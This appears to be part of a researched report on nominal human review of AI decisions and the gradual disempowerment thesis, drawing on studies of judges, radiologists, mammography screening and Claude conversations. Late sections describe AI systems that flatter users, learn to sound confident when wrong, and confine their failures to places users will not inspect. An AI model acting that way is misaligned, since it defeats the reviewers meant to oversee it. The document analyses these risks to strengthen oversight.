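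In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed methods to account for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. They also found that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Taking the power to override away from everyone would prevent those judges' better decisions.

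### People and AI compared with the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a caseworker does.

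People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do when approving an AI's decision. There was a gain of 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though chance could explain it.

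The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
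|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A nominal reviewer who approved every answer would score 73% on both tasks, 4 points better than people who tried to judge the hotel reviews and 17 points worse than those who judged the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, but they did not test this.

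Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its latest run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. That second figure is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage.

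Experiments had better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the finding is a reason to try dividing the work, but it doesn't prove that it helps.

Both reviews also compare the combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone, which the researchers identified afterwards. An office has to know in advance whether its system or its caseworkers are better, and for which claims.

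### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined why people add so little to a good system. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the image alone, with an AI's estimate of the likelihood of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Although the AI had only the image, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

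Seeing the AI's estimate moved the radiologists about 18% closer to it but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's estimate helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated it as an independent opinion, although both estimates were based on the same X-ray. A radiologist who is fairly sure a lung is clear may raise her estimate of the chance of disease when the AI reports 40%, even if that figure comes from the same faint shadow she has already considered and dismissed.

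Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The radiologists did not achieve this, so the researchers calculated how a hospital should use the AI's estimate to decide who reads each case. For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should read almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, people should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. Few cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer before deciding, which is how most products that ask a person to approve work.

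This calculation assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if training taught them to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. About 48% of their participants already did better with the AI's help, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use either to select them.

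### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to reduce the number of human mammogram readings without letting it decide alone. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, in the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists first looked at the images without the AI's marks and then, for scores of 8 and above, with them. They were instructed to call back the riskiest 1% of women for further tests unless the AI's alarm was obviously false.

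The figures in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

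| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and screening found 76 more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient, though the trial found no increase in the lowest grade of early cancer. The main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. That number was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference (the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher). The result met the trial's goal of showing that the new procedure was no more than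 20% worse.

MASAI supports moving human attention to the cases that need it most. It does not show that the remaining radiologist was unnecessary, because at least one person read every examination. It also does not show how closely radiologists read the low-risk images. They could see the score as they read, and a score of 2 may have led them to look quickly. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and one hospital unit did all the reading.

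*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, points out that whoever runs the screening programme controls how much work the AI saves, because they choose the risk score at which a second person reads the image. Someone has to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable in return for fewer readings.

### When review is worth its cost

A reviewer can improve the results of a system that is more accurate than she is, provided she rejects the right drafts. With the AI's error rate p, her catch rate c and her false-rejection rate f, review is worth having when

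pc × E > (1 − p)f × R + K

where E is the average harm from an error that she could have caught, R is the average harm from rejecting a correct output, and K is the cost of reviewing one output.

Suppose the office's system errs in 2% of drafts, and a caseworker catches half of those errors and rejects 1% of correct drafts. A wrong decision does €600 of harm, a false rejection costs €100 because a colleague has to look again, and six minutes of her time cost €4 (all invented figures). For 1,000 drafts:

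| | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 10 | €6,000 saved |
| Correct drafts rejected | 9.8 | €980 lost |
| Drafts reviewed | 1,000 | €4,000 spent |
| **Net gain** | | **€1,020** |

Review is barely worth its cost here. If the system improves and nothing else changes, review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 1.7%. But people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so her catch rate would probably fall too, and review would stop being worthwhile at a higher error rate. If her false rejections led to wrong decisions instead of short delays, each would do €600 of harm, and the office would lose €3,880 on the same 1,000 drafts.

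Even if the reviewer's time were free and both mistakes, approving a wrong draft and rejecting a correct one, did equal harm, her rejections would do more good than harm only if she were sufficiently more likely to reject a wrong draft than a correct one. If the AI's error rate is 2%, she must be more than 49 times as likely; if it is 25%, more than three times. Reviewers therefore need to be much better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones when the system is very accurate, and the objection gets stronger as AI improves.

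A nominal reviewer who approves everything fails the test whatever the figures are, because she catches no errors and still takes time. On accuracy alone, the office should either make her review substantive or abolish it. Keeping it unchanged may also do harm that the formula leaves out, by creating the false reassurance that Green describes.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

The error rate in the formula can only be measured against known right answers. Most of the chest conditions in the study by Agarwal and colleagues have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. "More accurate" therefore means that the AI matched that combined opinion more often than most participants did. The main results held under other definitions of a correct answer, but in some cases the definition changed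 which answer counted as right.

A caseworker may have to decide whether a claimant's hardship is exceptional, and two careful colleagues can both read the file correctly and still disagree. Weighing the harms E and R also takes judgement, because somebody has to decide how bad an eviction is compared with an overpayment.

This limits the accuracy objection but does not show that a person must decide each claim. If the outcome depends on which caseworker opens the file, claimants may prefer a system that applies one standard to all of them. People could debate and set that standard, then decide the disputed claims themselves. A nominal reviewer does neither, and her signature can hide that the system's interpretation of "exceptional" has become the office's policy.

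### Shared errors and changed conditions

Twenty caseworkers who each get 3% of claims wrong will make different mistakes. A single system with the same error rate may repeat one mistake, for instance by misreading the residence rule for every student who applies. The error rate doesn't show that one group bears most of the harm, or that the office may have to reopen hundreds of claims at once.

A nominal reviewer would sign every such refusal, while a substantive reviewer might notice the third or fourth and report it. But she may misread in the same way as the system, just as the radiologists' readings tended to go wrong in the same direction as the AI's. Systemic oversight is more likely to find the pattern because it compares results across many claims.

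An AI's accuracy can also change when conditions differ from those in which it was measured. MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one AI system. Lång told ecancer that screening programmes need continuous monitoring because the effects of AI may vary between regions and over time. A benefits system that erred in 2% of last year's claims may do much worse after parliament changes the rules.

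The problem is greater for systems that do many kinds of analysis. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool because its accuracy on a defined task is known. To find an error in a general-purpose system's analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct answer or do the analysis herself. The paper concludes that such oversight is incoherent if the office also expects the system to save that time. This conclusion is too strong for errors that are quick to check, such as a rent figure that differs from the tenancy agreement. It does apply to a judgement about a whole file, where the claim that the AI is more accurate may not be based on any measurement.

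Regular blind reviews of a sample would detect a rising error rate with much less work than reading every draft. Caseworkers who only click approve would neither detect it nor be ready to take over if the system failed.

### A hearing, and someone who is responsible

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, including justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. It advises lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machine rather than carelessly adding a person to it.

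A claimant who is about to lose her income may want to explain herself to someone who can understand what that loss would mean. An essay in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, argues that courts and other bureaucracies owe people this chance. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the one who hears must be the one who decides. The essay's argument does not depend on the caseworker being more accurate than the AI. If the caseworker is less accurate, the office has to choose between more hearings and fewer mistakes.

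The argument for a hearing is strongest for refusals, since few claimants would want one before the office grants them everything they asked for. An appeal could provide that hearing if the official who listens can also change the outcome. A nominal reviewer cannot provide it, because she does not hear from the claimant or decide the claim. Claimants may also never ask for a hearing if they believe a caseworker has weighed their circumstances.

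Responsibility is a harder case, because even people who make the decision themselves may feel less responsible once an algorithm advises them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared judges' bail decisions with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds the results consistent with judges having less to fear from a mistake when an algorithm had recommended the same decision. Less fear could be bad if it makes judges careless, or good if fear of blame had led them to jail people they would otherwise have released.

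A nominal reviewer puts her name on the letter, but she cannot explain a decision she did not make. The managers who chose the system, set its rules and accepted its error rate could answer for those choices, so the office could put their names on the letter instead.

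## What does nominal review mean for the argument that humans could lose influence gradually?

Managers can answer for a system's decisions only while they can still change what the system does. According to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, people could lose that kind of influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small substitutions of AI for human work and judgement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to take power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

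1. Institutions such as markets and governments serve people fairly well. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the institutions also need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI could reduce that need by doing most of the thinking that institutions now pay people for. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to others.
3. Competition rewards the change. A firm that insists on close human oversight may be slower than its rivals, and a state that does so may fall behind other states.
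4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. Where an institution already profits from something harmful, AI can help it do more of the same.
5. The losses spread from one institution to another. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let it replace more.
6. People may end up unable to influence outcomes or command resources, and unable to reverse the change.

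Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked throughout this process. People might even grow richer while they lose control, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the worse case, people could no longer afford necessities such as energy and land.

The argument is mostly conceptual, and nobody has observed the whole sequence it describes with AI. Its main historical parallel is states that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can ignore them more easily.

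### What a nominal reviewer no longer supplies

Kulveit and colleagues give two examples of how needing people restrains an institution. Officials use discretion when they apply a law, and soldiers can refuse an order. A caseworker has a little of the same power. If a new rule would cut off a family over one missing form, she can call them, look for an exception, or tell her manager that the rule produces absurd results. If she approves the AI's refusal without reading it, or is not allowed to overturn it, she exercises none of this discretion. In an agency with 20,000 such reviewers, people have much less influence over decisions than the size of the staff would lead one to expect.

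Kulveit and colleagues leave for future research the question of how to distinguish between "beneficial AI augmentation of human capabilities and problematic displacement of human influence". Nominal review makes this harder, because both can produce the same job titles and signatures. It could also distort the measures they propose, which include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. If a company counts every signed decision as human and every approved payment as supervised, both figures will stay low even after its reviewers stop reading what they approve.

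"Gradual Disempowerment" lists laws requiring human oversight among its remedies. But it warns that companies may have strong incentives to delegate authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law", and it expects such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Nominal review lets a company comply with the wording of an oversight law while defeating its purpose. Cigna did this if former employees are right that its reviewers denied claims without reading them.

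Cases like this are good evidence for one part of the thesis, that an organisation can stop relying on people's judgement while still employing them, and may save money by doing so. They don't show that the resulting decisions serve people worse overall, that the damage spreads between institutions, or that nobody could reverse it. Cigna's system compared two codes with a list, so an organisation doesn't need advanced AI to make its reviewers nominal. Earlier examples of unread paperwork did not end human influence over society.

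People outside the companies also objected, with some success. Patients took Cigna to court, and on appeal Uber's drivers won their argument about human involvement. Those corrections were slow, but they worked because judges still decided for themselves. The full thesis is about a world where AI also does most of the work in courts, ministries and newspapers, so an objection to one automated decision goes to another automated process. Existing studies of reviewers cannot show how likely that is.

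### 420 corrections or 2,400

One possible measure of reviewers' influence is the share of outcomes they change. Suppose an agency's system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 3,000 wrong. One team of reviewers catches 14% of the errors, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, and another catches 80%. Suppose also that neither team rejects any correct decisions.

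| | Team that catches 14% | Team that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 420 | 2,400 |
| Share of all outcomes changed | 0.42% | 2.4% |
| Wrong decisions left | 2,580 | 600 |
| Corrections if 20,000 decisions were wrong | 2,800 | 16,000 |

Both teams leave more than 97% of outcomes as the system proposed them. By that measure, neither has much influence, although the second is almost six times as likely to stop an error. Both change few outcomes because the system is usually right, so the share they change depends more on the system's accuracy than on how well they review.

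The last row is more informative about power because it concerns what would happen if the system's proposals changed. If a faulty update caused 20,000 wrong decisions and the catch rates stayed the same, the second team would catch most of them, while the first would miss most. Reviewers can also have influence without rejecting anything. A legislature may drop a bill because it expects a veto, and an agency may likewise adjust its system because it knows caseworkers would refuse certain drafts.

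A high catch rate shows only that reviewers enforce a standard, which someone else may have set. If the agency's rules are harsh, 2,400 corrections make its letters follow them more closely. That helps claimants whom the system wrongly refused, but it gives caseworkers no say in the rules.

### Testing who has influence

Answering five questions would be more informative than counting reviewers or overrides. Nobody has tested the questions as a set, and the answers may support different conclusions.

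*Would outcomes change if the office approved every draft automatically?* The office can use past decisions to answer this only for the kinds of drafts the system has already produced. It could also run an exercise using invented claims, with drafts that follow a new policy that is lawful but plainly cruel, and see whether anyone objects. Caseworkers who catch misread payslips but approve all of these drafts are checking accuracy without exercising discretion. The exercise matters because Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people who refuse to carry out a policy as well as those who correct mistakes in it.

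*Can the reviewers refuse together?* If one caseworker will not sign, her manager can give the file to a colleague. Strikes and mutinies have restrained employers and governments because many people refused at once and were hard to replace. If all 20 caseworkers refused to sign letters under a rule they believed to be unlawful, the manager might switch off the approval step and send the letters anyway, which would show that the office never needed their consent. A legal requirement for a signature gives them some power, even if they seldom use it, because the office cannot lawfully continue without them. But officials can also refuse to carry out a policy that voters chose, so the answer shows how much influence reviewers have but not whether they use it well.

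A caseworker who rejects a draft changes one outcome, while whoever sets the minimum debt for hardship to count as "exceptional" changes thousands, including many that no reviewer will see. An auditor could list every goal, threshold and other setting that affects outcomes, who can change it, and who has to agree. If the office accepted the vendor's default threshold without discussing it, its managers influenced that choice as little as a caseworker influences a draft she approves unread.

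*Do the reviewers have information that the AI did not select?* A selective summary can mislead even a careful caseworker, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem at the top of government, where officials may need other AI systems to check one system's decisions. To test whether the summaries affect decisions, the office could randomly give half its caseworkers the original files and the other half the summaries, then compare what they decide. A large difference would mean that whoever controls the summaries has some control over the outcome.

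*Could the work continue without the AI?* An office can credibly threaten to drop a system only if it could manage without it. If the staff who could decide claims unaided have lost the skill or been laid off, the vendor can raise its price or change its terms and the office will have to accept. Switching the system off for a week each year would show how many claims the staff can still decide. Dependence alone does not mean a loss of influence, since the office also depends on electricity and the power company has no say in who receives benefits. The threat is greater when the thing people depend on also shapes their decisions.

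A hospital might pass four of these tests and fail the last, because surgeons would not want to operate without modern equipment. An insurer's doctors might correct many errors but have no say in what the policy covers. The gradual disempowerment thesis would gain support if organisations increasingly failed all five tests, and if this was true of their leaders as well as the staff who handle individual cases.

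### When power moves to managers and vendors

If caseworkers stop deciding, their influence may pass to other people. Cigna chose the list that its doctors applied, and according to STAT, NaviHealth's managers set the target for their staff. On this reading, nominal review concentrates power among fewer people but does not take it away from humans altogether.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes responding to Kulveit's paper, makes the broader case for this reading. It accepts that once most people's labour has little value, they could lose influence to capital owners, executives and officials. But it questions how the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would also lose control if their systems reliably do what they want and warn them of danger. It offers a personal guess, not derived from data, that all humans losing power despite reliable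 AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

A vendor that supplies the same system to 50 benefits offices can change outcomes in all of them with a single update, and local managers may not notice. Those managers would keep their titles and budgets while power passed to the vendor. But the vendor's staff may also approve changes that an AI system proposed and tested. How much control people keep depends on how far up the organisation nominal review extends.

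Kulveit and colleagues imagine nominal review reaching the top of government. In their scenario, politicians still officially make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Formal authority can outlast real authority. Britain, for example, collects taxes in the king's name, although he doesn't decide how much people pay or how the government spends the money. But English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution, so the example shows the possible end state better than a gradual route to it.

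The known cases look more like power concentrating in a few people than like humans losing influence to AI. The doctors at Cigna and the case managers at NaviHealth handled individual decisions, while people above them appear to have kept control of the rules. The distinction may make little immediate difference to a patient whose insurer refuses a claim. It matters for the remedy, because voters can remove officials and courts can order executives to change a policy.

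Even so, a small group that no longer needs others to carry out its decisions is harder to restrain. Today, a minister who wants to cut off a group of claimants unlawfully needs many officials to go along. If those officials only click to approve, or the system no longer needs them, the minister faces one fewer check. So both readings give a reason to care whether ordinary reviewers can refuse.

### What people hand over to Claude

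People also approve what AI proposes outside work, for example when they send a partner a message it wrote. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied such behaviour in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

They treat a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who expressed regret.

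| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that beliefs had been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions had been distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgements had been distorted | None detected |

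Severe cases were rare, but a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. Some users sent relatives or romantic interests messages drafted by Claude, then immediately regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

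These rates are rough. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would miss anyone who later regretted a decision but never told Claude. They think the figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. However, the classifiers also made mistakes. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but one level can separate a moderate case from a severe one. The study covers one company's product, two of its authors work for that company, and two others helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

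Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

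The study suggests how such individual effects could contribute to a loss of influence across society. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If the output of those who use AI reflects its values more than their own, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people want. The study did not test this, and messages to a romantic partner are weak evidence about how governments or companies will behave.

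The study's definition of disempowerment also does not test whether people have influence at work. A caseworker may know that a refusal is unfair and sign it to meet her target. Her action conflicts with her values, but no chat transcript would show it. Another caseworker may have no power to change any decision, but the definition would not count her as disempowered if she agrees with them all.

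### Could careless approvals train the system?

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, so training on such ratings could reward the behaviour that earned them. Mitchell and colleagues suspect a similar feedback loop in AI agents, in which training rewards whatever tired users approve. Developers could reinforce such behaviour unintentionally whenever they treat an approval as evidence that the work was good.

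In the example of 100,000 decisions, the team that catches 14% of errors approves 2,580 wrong decisions. If the developer trains the system on those approvals, it gets credit for those mistakes. This doesn't necessarily teach the system to seek easy approval. If reviewers miss errors at random, their approvals make the training data less accurate without favouring any style of writing. If a reviewer approves everything, the system cannot learn from her which drafts people prefer.

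The danger comes from reviewers who skim. Suppose half of the 3,000 wrong drafts sound hesitant and half sound confident. The team rejects 24% of the hesitant ones and 4% of the confident ones, again 420 in total. Because the team approves more of the confident wrong drafts, training on its decisions could make the system sound more confident when it is wrong. The next team would then catch fewer errors, and training on its approvals would reinforce this tendency. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its user is unlikely to inspect could limit its failures to those areas.

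Mitchell and colleagues did not test the loop. The closest evidence comes from Sharma's study, which examined a preference model, used by developers during training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

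That result counts against the idea that training on human preferences always makes the problem worse, but this preference model also did little to correct it. The experiment used artificial prompts and concerned personal advice, not approvals of an agent's actions. Developers have also begun to replace human feedback with AI feedback, which would weaken the proposed loop but also reduce whatever correction attentive people now provide.

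A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on approvals confirmed by a blind second review and the other on approvals from the end of long sessions. New reviewers would then check drafts from both copies, with the same number and kinds of errors in each set. If the hypothesis is right, they would catch a smaller share of the errors from the copy trained on late-session approvals. Until someone runs this test, developers can follow a more modest recommendation by Mitchell and colleagues and check approvals against an independent measure of how well people reviewed the work.

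### Ownership, law and honest advisers

Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis argue that people could keep control without doing the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people would still own companies and land if wages disappeared, and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't require AI to own anything, since an owner can let AI run her business unsupervised and keep the profits.

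Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who argues that ownership does not secure power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. An owner who never checks what AI does with her money resembles the caseworker who only clicks approve. The owner keeps the profits as long as the system serves her and the state enforces her claim. People who own little would depend on redistribution, and a government that pays its citizens instead of relying on their taxes has less reason to listen to them. These replies show only that ownership could fail to protect people's influence.

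Political rights offer another protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expects AI agents to help write and enforce the law as well as obey it, and warns that this could gradually disempower people. Voting would then preserve people's influence only under the same conditions that make a caseworker's review effective. Legislators need to be able to reject an AI-drafted bill, and they need information that the AI did not choose for them and officials who will carry out their decision.

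*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is more pessimistic. It uses a formal model of bargaining between people and AI, in which the gains from trading with people fall to zero as the AI stops depending on them. People can keep the share of resources they need only while the AI's dependence on them and what it would lose in a conflict together exceed that share. The model assumes that AI has interests that conflict with people's. Kulveit's argument does not need that assumption, so rejecting the model would not refute the argument.

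The notes also suggest that honest AI advisers could tell people when they are losing control and help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to represent people's interests. Such advisers would have to work for the person they advise. A claimant with a basic chatbot may stand little chance against a ministry with thousands of more capable systems. She may also prefer an adviser that flatters her, as the ratings in Sharma's study suggest some users do. In an attempt to strengthen the thesis, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which most people choose AI that plays down the risks, even though honest systems are available.

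It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since a reliable system might serve people better than they serve themselves. This extends the accuracy objection from single decisions to whole institutions. But a system can be better than people at pursuing today's goals and still leave them unable to change those goals later. Someone who cares mainly about good outcomes might accept that, while someone who values self-government would not, however well the system performed.

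A final objection is that a gradual process should give people time to notice the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the process may weaken the institutions people would use to correct it. Nominal review can also hide the problem, because an agency that reports only whether a person signed each decision will still report 100% after its caseworkers stop reading the files. Regular tests with deliberately planted errors could reveal the change while the agency still employs people who know how to decide a claim.
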